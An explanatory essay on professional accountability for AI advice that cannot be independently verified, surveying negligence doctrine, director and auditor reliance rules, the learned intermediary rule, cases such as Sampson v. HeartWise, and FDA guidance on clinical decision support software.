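# Can Professionals Remain Accountable for Advice They Cannot Independently Verify?

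## What does it mean to answer for advice, and to verify it?

Doctors, lawyers and engineers are accountable for the advice they give or approve. An accountable person must explain a decision and bear consequences for it, such as damages, discipline or the loss of a licence. This assumes that the professional can judge the advice. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now recommend treatments, draft court filings and help design structures. The person who approves their output often lacks the time to check it, and sometimes could not check it even with unlimited time.

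Suppose an intensive care doctor is treating a patient with falling blood pressure and sepsis, a runaway reaction to infection. The usual treatment starts with a large volume of intravenous fluid. An AI system connected to the patient's record recommends giving much less fluid and starting early on a drug that tightens the blood vessels. The system bases this on a pattern across tens of thousands of earlier patients, but it cannot show the pattern in a form the doctor could test. The advice doesn't look absurd. The patient may die whether the doctor approves or rejects it, and the doctor has about ten minutes to decide.

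This patient is fictional, but AI is already common in medical practice. The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US doctors, surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and February 2026. Its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that 72% of those who answered the question used at least one AI application in their practice, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. The AMA's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, gives a figure of 81%, but this includes another 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. Much of the use does not directly involve decisions about a particular patient. For example, 39% had AI summarise research and standards of care, while 17% used it to assist with diagnosis. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that by November more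 than half of physicians in a survey by Doximity, an online network for doctors, said they used AI daily.

The AMA also asked which regulatory action would most increase physicians' trust in AI. Clear rules on liability were the most common first choice, at 31%.

### Forms of accountability

Liability, the legal duty to pay compensation for harm, is one form of accountability, and the others can arise without it. The doctor in the intensive care unit may first have to explain the decision to the family, to a hospital review, and perhaps to a coroner. "The system recommended it" is a weak explanation if the doctor has nothing to add. A licensing board can go further and reprimand the doctor, restrict the doctor's practice, or withdraw the licence. Because the board judges whether the doctor is fit to treat future patients, it can act on careless conduct even if nobody was injured.

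Judges have a separate power to penalize lawyers who appear before them. A lawyer who cites an invented precedent in a brief may be fined or ordered to pay the other side's costs, even if the opponent spots it quickly and the client loses nothing. Who bears the consequences also varies, since an insurer usually pays a doctor's damages but the doctor alone bears a suspension.

Most claims for damages against professionals are for negligence, and the person suing must prove duty, breach, causation and harm. Duty is seldom in dispute once a doctor has started treating a patient. Breach means that the doctor fell below the standard of care, which is how a reasonable member of the profession would act in the circumstances. Courts have long had to decide what that standard requires of someone who relies on another's expertise. Harm means an injury for which courts can award compensation, so a near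 miss does not count.

Causation is harder than it sounds, and a little arithmetic shows why. Suppose that 40 of every 100 patients like this one die on the usual treatment and 50 die on the treatment the AI recommends. Suppose also that the AI's treatment saves nobody whom the usual one would have lost. Of the 50 who die, 40 would have died anyway, so the chance that the advice caused any particular death is 10 in 50, or 20%. Civil courts generally ask whether the breach more likely than not caused the harm. Each family would fail that test, although the advice was bad and killed ten patients in every hundred. (Some US states soften the rule by compensating for a lost chance of survival.)

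Under strict liability, the person suing must still prove harm and its cause, but not breach, so they need not show that anyone was careless. The standard example is a manufacturing defect, where the company pays for the resulting injuries however good its quality control was. The difference matters a great deal for advice that is hard to check, because careful checking is no defence under strict liability. In negligence, a doctor who acted reasonably but turned out to be wrong owes nothing, so the case may depend on how much checking a reasonable doctor would have done.

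### Four ways to verify advice

Verifying advice means finding out whether it is right without relying on the adviser's word. A professional can redo the work, test the result, examine the reasons, or compare the advice with an independent source. The effort this takes varies enormously, depending more on the kind of advice than on the diligence of the person checking.

Checking advice against an independent source is easiest when the advice is a court citation. A lawyer who gets a case name from an AI system can look it up in a legal database and know within a minute or two whether the case exists. Finding out whether the case supports the argument takes longer, because somebody has to read the judgment. Doctors also have to check both that a source exists and that it supports the advice. OpenEvidence is an AI platform that answers clinicians' questions with references to the medical literature.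 *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of 11 early evaluations, found that the platform avoided fabricated citations but still made errors of interpretation while citing its sources accurately. A doctor who confirmed only that the cited papers were real would have missed those errors.

An engineer can redo a simple beam calculation by hand. For a beam that rests on a support at each end and carries an evenly spread load, the greatest bending moment (the turning effect the beam must resist) is wL²/8, where w is the load per metre and L is the span. A load of 10 kilonewtons per metre over 6 metres gives 45 kilonewton-metres. If the software printed 450, the engineer would catch the error within five minutes. No such formula covers a whole tower in an earthquake, so redoing that work may mean building a second computer model, which can take weeks.

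Testing the result can be dangerous as well as slow. Suppose an AI system marks a shadow on a brain scan as a tumour. A radiologist can look again, but that gives only a second opinion on the same image. To settle the question, a surgeon may have to drill through the skull and take a sample, or the patient may have to wait weeks or months for another scan, and a tumour could grow in that time.

The reasons for a cancer drug dose are sometimes easy to examine. Oncologists commonly set the dose of carboplatin, a chemotherapy drug, by multiplying a target exposure by the patient's kidney filtration rate plus 25. A target of 5 and a filtration rate of 90 millilitres per minute give 5 × 115, or 575 milligrams, and a pharmacist can check both the inputs and the arithmetic. Suppose an AI system instead recommends 430 milligrams for the same patient because of some combination of genetic markers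 and past blood counts. It may give a fluent explanation, but unless the pharmacist can check that explanation against something else, accepting it only means trusting the system a second time. Giving the dose and waiting would not show whether it was right either, because patients can relapse on the right dose or recover on the wrong one.

### Verifying an answer and validating a tool

Relying on advice means acting on it without having verified it. A doctor who relies on an AI system may still know a good deal about it if someone has validated it by measuring how often it is right over many cases. In the AMA survey, 88% of physicians said it was important for a trusted body to validate a tool's safety and efficacy and keep monitoring them.

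In October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a test of a diagnostic system that simulates a panel of doctors, asking questions and ordering tests one step at a time. According to ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026), the system correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 difficult cases from a leading medical journal, while generalist physicians, who could consult reference works, averaged 36.1%. On 325 emergency department records, the system scored 80.3% and physicians 46.8%. In this simulation, a second AI system supplied the findings from each record, and specialists might have narrowed the gap on cases in their own fields.

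An earlier study, which used actual cases from a Boston emergency department, had similar results. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reported that OpenAI's o1 reasoning model matched and often outperformed doctors. That model dates from 2024, and much stronger ones have followed. Even so, epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), a synopsis for clinicians, advised doctors to treat such models as an aid until researchers have validated them prospectively, on new patients as they arrive.

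An accuracy of 83.2% across 304 cases implies about 51 wrong diagnoses, but a doctor cannot tell from the percentage whether a particular answer is one of them. The doctor's disagreement is also weak evidence that an answer is wrong. If both success rates held on the same cases, the system would be right and the doctor wrong in at least 47.1% of them, which is the gap between the two rates. The doctor could be right and the system wrong in at most 16.8%.

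The doctor may still be able to check the advice, because recognising a right answer can be much easier than finding it. A doctor who would never have thought of a rare disease may be able to confirm it with a single blood test once somebody has suggested it.

### Three obstacles to checking

A doctor in intensive care may be unable to check advice because they lack the time, lack access to the inputs or reasons behind it, or lack the competence to judge it. People often treat these as the same problem, but their remedies have little in common.

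With a day instead of ten minutes, the doctor could read the main trials on fluids in sepsis and talk to colleagues. A hospital can sometimes provide that time by hiring more staff or by using the AI system only for decisions that can safely wait.

A doctor may be unable to verify advice because she lacks access to the information behind it. The system may have used an outdated body weight from the record, or been trained on patients very different from this one, and the screen shows neither. The hospital and the maker could fix much of this by displaying the inputs and disclosing how they built and tested the system. But disclosing the contents of a neural network would not help, because it stores what it has learned as a vast array of numbers, and a doctor who had all of them would be no better able to judge the advice.

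At that point the obstacle is competence. The doctor might have a week, all the inputs and a full written analysis, but if the analysis depends on an interaction between immune signals that intensive care training does not cover, the doctor could read every page and still not know whether it is right. Of the three obstacles, only this one remains however much time and information the doctor has, short of the years needed to train in another field.

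Clinicians already ask AI many questions from outside their own fields. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes research, published in October 2026, on about 950,000 US clinicians who used OpenEvidence. The platform's monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026), the share of questions outside the clinician's own field ranged from 35% in some specialties to 88% in emergency medicine. Three of the researchers work for the company behind the platform, and the study did not assess whether the answers were right. Clinicians may also know enough to judge answers outside their specialty, since emergency physicians, for example, deal with other specialties' illnesses all day. These percentages therefore overstate how often the competence obstacle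 arises.

Physicians also asked far more about treatment (33.1% of their questions) than about diagnosis (13.9%). Most published evaluations have tested diagnosis and examination questions, as *OpenEvidence* (2026), a post on a blog for Swiss doctors, pointed out, so there is little validation for the questions physicians ask most. Good results in diagnosis may not carry over to treatment. The Conversation's *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (2026) judged that doctors are still better at weighing treatment options.

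When a doctor lacks the competence to judge a piece of advice, somebody else usually has it. An intensive care doctor can call an immunologist and rely on the answer, as doctors did long before AI. But if the advice rests on a pattern that no specialist recognises, the doctor can judge it only by the system's record on past patients and by whether anything looks wrong about its advice for this one.

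## How does the law treat professionals who rely on others' expertise?

During many cancer operations, the surgeon sends a piece of tissue to a pathologist, who freezes it, examines a thin slice under a microscope and reports, usually within half an hour, whether the tumour reaches the edge of what the surgeon has removed. If it does, the surgeon removes more tissue. Few surgeons could read the slide as well as the pathologist, and they are not expected to. They rely on the report, just as company directors rely on auditors to examine the accounts, and auditors rely on valuers to estimate what a company's buildings are worth.

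Professionals have long relied on advice they haven't verified, and doing so is often lawful. In a negligence claim, the court asks whether relying on the advice was reasonable in the circumstances, and usually starts with what the profession normally does.

### Custom and its limits

English courts start from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). John Bolam was severely injured during electroconvulsive therapy, in which doctors pass a current through the brain to cause a seizure. His doctors gave him no muscle relaxant and did not hold him down. Medical opinion was divided on both precautions, and the hospital won. As Berz (2026) summarises the rule in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, doctors are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper. So if responsible surgeons act on pathology reports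 without reading the slides, a surgeon who does the same has met the standard of care.

A court may also reject a professional practice that does not withstand logical analysis, even if an expert supports it. The House of Lords held this in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), where a doctor failed to attend a two-year-old boy who was struggling to breathe. The boy suffered brain damage and later died. The doctor said that she would not have put a tube into his airway even if she had come, so the judges had to decide whether leaving him without one would have been negligent. The expert witnesses disagreed, and the judges accepted the opinion that favoured the doctor. Courts seldom reject a practice that an expert supports, but one did in *Marriott v West Midlands Health Authority*, reported in 1999, where a family doctor lost for not sending a man with a head injury back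 to hospital. The risk of a serious complication was small, but the consequences of missing it were grave.

American judges had gone further decades earlier. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their coal barges in a gale off the New Jersey coast. Radio forecasts had warned of the gale, but the tugs had no working receivers. Most tug owners did not supply them, but Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole trade may be too slow to adopt a new device.

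The Washington State Supreme Court applied this reasoning to medicine in *Helling v. Carey* (1974). Barbara Helling lost most of her field of vision to glaucoma, a disease in which pressure inside the eye damages the optic nerve. She was 32 when her ophthalmologists first measured the pressure, about nine years after she first consulted them. Ophthalmologists did not routinely test patients under 40 because only about one in 25,000 of them had the disease. The court still found the doctors negligent because the test was cheap and harmless.

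Hand later put this kind of reasoning into a formula that says people should take a precaution if its burden (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) times the size of the loss (L). Assuming a pressure test costs $5, finding one case among 25,000 patients would cost $125,000, and most people would value their sight at more than that. This figure excludes the cost of following up healthy patients with high pressure. Few courts have followed *Helling*, and Washington's legislature passed a statute the next year meant to restore the profession's own standard.

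Weighing the burden of checking against the risk of not checking still matters for AI advice. Looking up a cited case is so quick that a court could find it careless to file unchecked citations even if every lawyer did it. Reliance is easier to defend when checking a diagnosis means drilling into the patient's skull. P. Berz, who notes that the formula for this comparison is not part of English law, argues that the calculation can't be completed when an AI system is too opaque for anyone to estimate the risk in the individual case.

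### What directors, auditors and specialists may take on trust

Some rules deal with reliance directly. Many large US companies are incorporated in Delaware. Under subsection (e) of the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* (2024), directors who rely in good faith on an outside adviser are "fully protected" if they reasonably believe the matter is within the adviser's professional or expert competence and the company selected the adviser with reasonable care. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Experts and the Defense of Reliance in Delaware Corporate Law* (2018), directors often rely on accountants to review financial statements, lawyers to assess whether dividends are legal, and investment banks to advise on transactions.

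The law limits how far directors can rely on others in good faith. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the directors of Trans Union, a railcar-leasing company, approved its sale at a two-hour meeting after a 20-minute talk by the chief executive. They had no valuation study and did not ask how he had arrived at the price. The Delaware Supreme Court refused to protect them because the statute does not cover blind reliance. In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), a dispute over the Walt Disney Company's payment to its departing president, the same court added that expert advice does not excuse directors who miss something so obvious that overlooking it is grossly negligent. A California statute, reproduced in ECHO's *§7231*, similarly allows directors of certain nonprofit corporations to rely on experts only "after reasonable inquiry" when the circumstances call for it.

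Australian directors must examine some matters themselves. In *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Healey* (2011), a Federal Court of Australia case, the companies regulator sued the directors of Centro, a shopping-centre group, over its 2007 accounts. Centro had classed about A$1.5 billion of short-term liabilities as long-term, according to the law firm Cooper Grace Ward, and had failed to disclose guarantees of about US$1.75 billion. Neither management nor the outside auditor had corrected the accounts. The directors argued that the volume of board papers had obscured the information. Halseys' *Directors' duties* reports that the court said they should have taken more time to read the papers.

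In a passage quoted in Clayton Utz's *What does the Centro case mean for directors?*, Justice Middleton required directors only to understand "basic accounting conventions" and to read the financial statements with proper diligence. He did not expect them to be accountants. The errors were obvious to anyone who knew the company's debts, which the directors knew or should have known. The penalties were mild. The court fined the chief executive A$30,000 and banned the chief financial officer from managing companies for two years. The non-executive directors received only a declaration that they had broken the law.

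The Centro directors failed to use knowledge that they had or should have had, whereas a surgeon waiting for a pathologist needs knowledge that surgeons normally lack. This distinction matters because professionals use AI both inside and outside their own fields. A radiologist who accepts an AI system's reading of a scan without looking at the scan is in much the same position as the Centro directors.

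The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which sets audit standards for US listed companies, allows auditors to use a specialist's work but requires them to assess the specialist's skill and any ties to the company being audited. If the company hired the specialist, auditors must also test the company data the specialist used and evaluate the specialist's methods and important assumptions.

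Suppose a valuer divides an office building's yearly rent of $4 million by a required return of 5% and arrives at $80 million. An auditor who has never valued a building can still check the rent by adding up the leases. If the rent is only $3.2 million, the same method gives $64 million, and the accounts overstate the building's value by a quarter. The 5% is harder to judge, but the auditor can compare it with the returns on recent sales of similar buildings.

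German courts apply a principle of trust (*Vertrauensgrundsatz*) to doctors from different specialties who treat the same patient. Each may assume that the other is working carefully, unless there are obvious signs of incompetence or error. The Federal Court of Justice limited this principle in 1999 in a case about squint surgery. The anaesthetist gave the patient pure oxygen, the eye surgeon sealed blood vessels with a hot instrument, and the resulting fire burned the patient's face. Each method was acceptable in its own specialty, but the court held that the doctors should have coordinated because combining the methods created the danger.

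### Would AI advice meet the same conditions?

These rules come from different countries and professions, but broadly they allow a professional to rely on an adviser if four conditions are met. The adviser must be competent, the question must fall within the adviser's field, the adviser must work from correct information, and there must be no warning sign that a competent professional would notice and look into before going further.

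A licence is rough evidence that a human adviser is competent. The nearest equivalent for an AI system is validation, which can go out of date whenever the maker changes the model. A hospital that tested a system in March may be using a different version by June. CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026) argues that when boards use AI to monitor their companies, Delaware law does not require directors to understand the model's inner workings, but does require them to make a good-faith effort to validate and supervise it.

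The wording of the statutes is another obstacle. Delaware's protection extends to advice from "any other person", and an AI system is not legally a person. California's general rule for directors also covers only specified people, such as employees, lawyers and accountants, according to a commentary on JD Supra. A director could instead rely on an employee who has used the system and vouches for the result, but the employee would need some basis for doing so.

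A pathologist asked about heart rhythm will normally suggest asking a cardiologist, but a general-purpose chatbot will usually just answer. The user therefore has to know which kinds of question it has been tested on. Many of the treatment questions physicians ask OpenEvidence, for example, probably go beyond what published evaluations cover. In Berz's view, relying on a device is also harder to justify if its maker did not intend it for the use in question, or if nobody has validated it on patients like the one being treated.

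Inputs are often the easiest condition to check. A doctor may be unable to follow a system's reasoning for giving a sepsis patient less fluid, but she can still see whether it has the right weight, blood pressure and kidney results if the screen shows them. With a human consultant, the doctor usually knows what information she passed on, whereas an AI system connected to the patient's record may collect its own.

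It is harder to decide what counts as a warning sign. Advice to give much less fluid contradicts the usual treatment, and a doctor might reasonably hesitate for that reason alone. But if every disagreement counted as a warning sign, doctors could follow AI only when it confirmed what they already thought, and they would lose its benefit when it was right and they were wrong. A more workable approach is to look for something specific, such as a wrong input, a conflicting laboratory result, or a patient unlike those in the validation study. Berz goes further and suggests that when the consequences are grave, the lack of any discernible reason for the advice may itself create a duty to investigate. That duty would cover the sepsis patient, but the doctor would have only ten minutes to investigate.

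### Consultants and laboratory instruments

Even if AI advice met all four conditions, there would be a serious objection to treating the system like a human consultant, because it cannot pay damages or lose a licence. When a surgeon reasonably relies on a pathologist's careless report, the pathologist has to explain the mistake and can lose their licence. The patient can sue the pathologist or the hospital that employs them, and the pathologist usually has insurance that pays if the patient wins damages. If the surgeon reasonably relies on an AI system instead, the surgeon's good defence may leave nobody to compensate the patient, unless the patient has a claim against the maker or the hospital.

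The surgeon can also phone the pathologist and ask how clear the result was. The pathologist, who has a reputation to protect, might admit that the slice was poor or re-examine it under the microscope. Current AI systems also answer follow-up questions, often at length, but their explanations may not describe what produced the advice, and the system loses nothing if an explanation is wrong.

Doctors rely every day on laboratory instruments that have no licence or insurance and cannot answer questions. If an analyser reports a potassium level of 6.8 millimoles per litre, high enough to endanger the heart, the doctor acts on it, though few doctors could explain in detail how the machine measures potassium. Their reliance is reasonable largely because laboratory staff regularly test the machine with samples of known concentration, outside organisations send test samples to check the laboratory's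 accuracy, and a named director is accountable for the results.

Reliance can be lawful without a licensed adviser if there are other good grounds for trust. The comparison between AI and laboratory instruments works best for a system that answers one narrow question, such as whether a photograph of the retina shows diabetic eye disease. A hospital can test that system on images with known diagnoses, much as a laboratory runs control samples. A chatbot that gets a different question each time is harder to test this way. A laboratory can also check a surprising potassium result within the hour by testing fresh blood, but another sample would not settle how much fluid a sepsis patient needs.

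An instrument's errors can also go unnoticed for a long time. Doctors relied on pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, for decades before most of them knew that the devices miss low oxygen more often in patients with darker skin.

### The duty to cross-examine

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, takes the human consultant as the model. In Yao's account, a professional who relies on a consultant has a duty to "cross-examine" the advice by using independent judgement, rejecting advice that is obviously wrong, and asking for clarification when the advice is ambiguous or outside the consultant's demonstrated competence. A professional who follows a clearly unreasonable recommendation without verifying it is partly at fault. Yao presents this as existing law, but cites a tort treatise and a law review article rather than a court decision.

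The duty depends on what the consultant discloses. If consultants hide important information or present speculation as fact, liability can shift to them for negligent misrepresentation. The person suing must show that the consultant carelessly supplied false information in the course of business to guide someone else's decision, and that the recipient justifiably relied on it and suffered a loss. Yao would apply the same approach to AI developers, requiring them to show users the system's sources, its confidence, and any signs that a case is unlike those in its training data. A developer that concealed uncertainty could be liable, while a professional who ignored clear warnings would bear more of the blame.

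A hypothetical example shows how much such warnings could help. Suppose a system gives 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and flags 150 as uncertain, including 70 of the wrong ones. If professionals investigate the flagged recommendations and correct the errors, they still rely on 850 unflagged ones, of which 30 are wrong. The error rate among the advice they take on trust falls from 10% to about 3.5%. But the 30 remaining errors are unflagged, and if they also look plausible, cross-examination may not expose them. The proposal therefore does more to divide blame fairly than to help professionals check advice they otherwise couldn't.

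### The UK legal statement

In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of senior lawyers and judges, published a legal statement on liability for AI harms. The statement is not binding, but English judges have adopted the group's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, according to Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI*. The Taskforce concluded that existing English law can resolve most disputes about harm from AI and that no new legislation is needed.

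Under the statement, professionals must do due diligence on a system before using it for clients, especially if it is new or comes from an untested provider. They should make sure it has been tested enough for the task and be able to explain to clients in broad terms how it works. Those who fail to oversee its outputs are likely to be negligent, and oversight may include identifying and addressing the risk of errors and biases. Much of this concerns the system rather than its individual answers, so it seems to allow professionals to rely on answers that nobody has verified. The Taskforce also accepted that a professional could be negligent for not using AI, much as the tug owner was at fault for not supplying radios.

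The law firm Clyde & Co applied the statement to medicine in *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) and expects *Bolam* to remain central. It advises clinicians who use chatbots to record why they chose the tool, what they asked, how they applied the output to the patient, and why they agreed with it. Clinicians who could not judge the advice will find it difficult to explain why they agreed, but they could honestly record that the system was validated for this kind of patient, that the inputs were right, and that they saw no warning sign.

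If a clinician reasonably relied on an AI tool but its output was wrong and harmed the patient, Clyde & Co expects the defence to argue that there was no breach, so the claim fails. The patient may have a stronger claim against the National Health Service (NHS) trust, the public body that runs the hospital. The trust has a duty of care that it cannot delegate, and is unlikely to escape liability by arguing that the tool was defective. The patient could also try to sue the company that developed or supplied the tool.

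## Does the doctor's last word shield the maker of the software?

A patient who has no claim against a doctor for relying on bad software advice may sue the software's maker instead. The maker can reply that it only gave advice and that a doctor made the decision. US drug companies have used a similar argument for decades. Under the learned intermediary rule, the maker of a prescription drug or medical device meets its duty to warn of dangers by warning the doctor, not the patient.

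### How the rule works

American courts trace the rule to a 1966 case brought by Maxine Cornish, a Kansas woman who took the drug chloroquine daily for about four years and suffered permanent damage to her sight. According to the opinion, reproduced in Go Syfert's *Sterling Drug, Inc., a Corp. v. Maxine F. Cornish* (1967), a British journal published the first article on the eye damage in October 1959, while she was still taking the drug. The maker, Sterling Drug, added the risk to a product card for doctors in 1960 but did not write to all doctors about it until January 1963, just after Cornish had stopped taking it.

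Sterling argued that it had no duty to warn of a reaction that would affect only a few unusually sensitive people. Some courts had accepted that argument for products sold over the counter, because a label doesn't help buyers who don't know they are sensitive. The appeals court held that a prescription drug was different because the patient's doctor was a "learned intermediary", who could watch for early symptoms if the company described them. The phrase, which now protects drug companies, first helped a patient win, and the court upheld her $80,000 judgment.

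Justice Groban set out the modern rule for the California Supreme Court in *Himes v. Somatics, LLC* (2024). The maker must tell doctors about any more than negligible risk that the profession doesn't already know. The doctor weighs that risk against the patient's needs and must tell the patient whatever matters to the decision. If the doctor fails to pass the warning on, the patient has a claim against the doctor but not the maker. If the maker never gave doctors an adequate warning, the patient can sue the maker. The rule covers only warnings, so it does not block a claim that the product was badly designed.

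The American Law Institute, whose Restatements summarise US case law, included the rule in its Restatement (Third) of Torts in 1998. Section 6(d) requires a maker to warn the health professionals who are in a position to reduce the risk. If the maker knows or should know that they are not in that position, it must warn the patient.

Vaccines are the standard example. In 1974 a federal appeals court upheld a verdict against the maker of a polio vaccine. A nurse at a Texas clinic had given the vaccine to a baby whom no doctor had assessed. The New Jersey Supreme Court made another exception in *Perez v. Wyeth* (1999). Wyeth had advertised Norplant, a contraceptive that doctors implant under the skin of the arm, directly to women. The court held that a company that advertises directly to patients must warn them as well as their doctors.

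Few states have followed New Jersey. West Virginia's highest court rejected the whole rule in 2007, but the legislature restored it in 2016. Critics say the rule belongs to an age when doctors decided for their patients. Girod (2007) describes that criticism in *The Learned Intermediary Doctrine* but defends the rule as an efficient way to protect patients.

### What a better warning would have changed

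A patient who proves that a warning was inadequate must also prove that a better one would have prevented the injury. That is difficult if the doctor testifies that he would have prescribed the product anyway.

Michelle Himes, like John Bolam, had electroconvulsive therapy. Her doctor gave it to her 26 times after at least nine drugs had failed to relieve her severe depression. She said it left her with permanent brain damage and memory loss, and that the device's maker, Somatics, had not warned her doctor of those risks. Somatics replied that the doctor would have recommended the treatment even with a stronger warning, and the evidence supported this.

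The California Supreme Court held that this did not defeat her claim. A patient can succeed by showing that the doctor would have passed the warning on and that a prudent person in her position would then have refused the treatment, even if the doctor still recommended it. Courts in some other states ask only whether the doctor would have changed the prescription. Boranian (2024), writing on a blog for lawyers who defend drug and device makers, complained that the ruling would lead to "outright speculation" about what patients would have done. Boranian reported that by September plaintiffs were already trying to extend the ruling.

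Suppose a maker knew that its sepsis system gave poor advice about patients with failing kidneys but did not tell hospitals. Such a patient could probably show that the doctor would have ignored the advice if warned. The patient would have a harder case if the maker had merely understated the overall error rate, because the doctor might say she would have followed the advice anyway. *Himes* would do little to help a patient who was too ill to discuss the treatment.

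The California court also did not decide what happens if the doctor never reads the maker's warnings. This could matter a great deal for software, because a hospital may buy it and keep documentation that the doctors who use it never see.

### Joshua Sampson's heart test

In 2023, the Alabama Supreme Court considered whether a software company was responsible for a patient's death (*Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*, FindLaw). The patient, Joshua Sampson, was 29. His father had died of a congenital heart defect, and the family wanted to know whether they had inherited it. His sister, a nurse, recommended a clinic in Albertville owned by two family doctors, William Nixon and Jeffrey Saylor. The clinic used a screening programme licensed from HeartWise, a company in Austin, Texas.

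In August 2015 the clinic's staff gave Sampson a battery of tests, including an ultrasound of the left side of his heart. They sent the measurements to HeartWise, where employees entered them into software that compared each result with set protocols and marked it "normal" or "abnormal". The report listed the heart measurements as normal, and no doctor at HeartWise reviewed it.

Saylor read the report, but he later testified that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound film before Sampson died. He also believed that HeartWise had never received the images. Saylor himself had read the electrocardiogram, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, and found it normal. A cardiologist who testified for the family said the tracing was so poor that he would have asked for another.

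On 18 September a nurse practitioner went through the report with Sampson and advised him to lose weight, exercise and stop using tobacco. According to his mother, he asked whether he was healthy and could get on with his life, and the nurse practitioner said yes. He collapsed at home on 5 October and died the same day. A private autopsy found that he had hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a congenital disease that thickens the heart muscle, and that it had caused a fatal disturbance of his heart rhythm.

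His widow, Alicia Sampson, sued HeartWise, the clinic and the doctors. The trial court ruled against her on every claim without a trial, and she appealed.

Alicia Sampson's negligence claim against HeartWise failed again. The company's licence gave the clinic "final decision-making authority" over patient care, and the court interpreted this to mean that HeartWise was responsible only for entering the data correctly and using accurate protocols. Sampson had not alleged a mistake in either, and had no evidence of one. She had alleged that HeartWise failed to interpret the tests, diagnose the disease and refer her husband to a cardiologist, but those were the doctors' responsibilities. She argued on appeal that HeartWise had designed the programme badly, but she had not alleged this in her complaint.

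Her own experts did not help this claim. The cardiologist said that HeartWise had built the programme for people in their fifties and that the clinic should never have put a 29-year-old through it. He said he was criticising the clinic, not HeartWise.

The court revived her fraud claim against HeartWise. The company had advertised a comprehensive screening, and the evidence would allow a jury to find that its website had helped persuade Sampson to go. One justice dissented, noting that Sampson had written only "Sister" on the form that asked how he had heard of the clinic. The fraud claim against the clinic failed because Sampson saw its brochure and sign only after he arrived for his appointment.

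The Supreme Court also revived the negligence claims against the doctors, because the trial court should not have dismissed those claims when the doctors had never asked it to. The Supreme Court did not decide whether the doctors had been careless.

*Sampson* is weak authority on AI. The court applied neither the learned intermediary rule nor any doctrine about AI, and its decision depended heavily on what the widow had alleged. A patient who claimed, with an expert's support, that a company's protocols were wrong might do better. The doctors in *Sampson* could also have checked the test result by asking a cardiologist to look at the film.

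The case shows how a contract can give doctors the last word without ensuring that they use it. HeartWise compared its programme to an X-ray, which a doctor orders and then interprets. But the doctors received a report that had already sorted the measurements into normal and abnormal, and nobody interpreted the image the measurements came from.

### An expert on the advice or on the software?

*Malpractice by a Computerized Decision-Support Tool?* (Weiss, 2018) describes *Skounakis v. Sotillo*, a New Jersey case that raised the learned intermediary rule more directly, though the court didn't rule on it. Melissa Skounakis died of a blocked coronary artery after her doctor prescribed phendimetrazine, an appetite suppressant, and liothyronine, a thyroid hormone, for weight loss. Her husband sued the doctor and the company whose software had allegedly endorsed the combination.

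The trial court excluded the husband's medical expert because he knew nothing about software, and dismissed the case. In March 2018 an appeals court reversed this. The expert, a heart specialist, had said that the two drugs were dangerous together, and he did not need to understand the program to say so.

This helps patients when software gives advice that ordinary medical knowledge can show is wrong. It helps less when an AI system relies on a pattern that no specialist recognises, because an expert could then call the advice unusual but might be unable to say that it was wrong.

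Weiss also asked whether the learned intermediary rule could protect the software company. Liothyronine's label warned against using it for weight loss or combining it with drugs such as phendimetrazine. If the program had told the doctor to read the label, the company could argue that she had received the warning and prescribed the drugs anyway. That seems a poor defence for a company whose program recommended what the label warned against, but the appeals court did not have to decide the question.

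### Software that a doctor can review

US device law also depends on what the doctor can judge. In the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, Congress exempted some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. Exempt software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or published studies, and support a health professional's decision about care. The maker must also intend it to let the professional "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

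A company may need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell software that fails any of these conditions, including the condition that a doctor can examine the reasons for its advice.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets the conditions. The maker should identify the intended users and patients, list the inputs, and describe in plain language how it developed and tested the software. Doctors should be able to see whether the data came from patients like theirs and how well the software performed. For each patient, the software should also point out missing or unexpected data.

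One of the FDA's examples is a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its maker trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites and tells doctors this. The program still fails the review condition because it doesn't show which information it took from the patient's record or which factors most influenced its suggestions, and because the maker hasn't said enough about the data for doctors to judge whether the results apply to their patients. By contrast, a program that ranks cancer drugs can pass if it gives doctors the full studies, explains the ranking and identifies the studies that best match the patient.

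Advice for urgent decisions cannot qualify, because the FDA thinks a doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis for it. The agency also says that urgency increases automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong. It treats software that raises an alarm for sepsis as a device, and a system that gives a doctor ten minutes to decide how to treat sepsis would almost certainly be one too. Other cases are less clear because, as Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out, the FDA has not defined "time-critical".

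Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) report in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the FDA issued the January revisions without first seeking public comment, and that its commissioner promised alongside them to "cut unnecessary regulation". The FDA says, for example, that it will not enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, as long as only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

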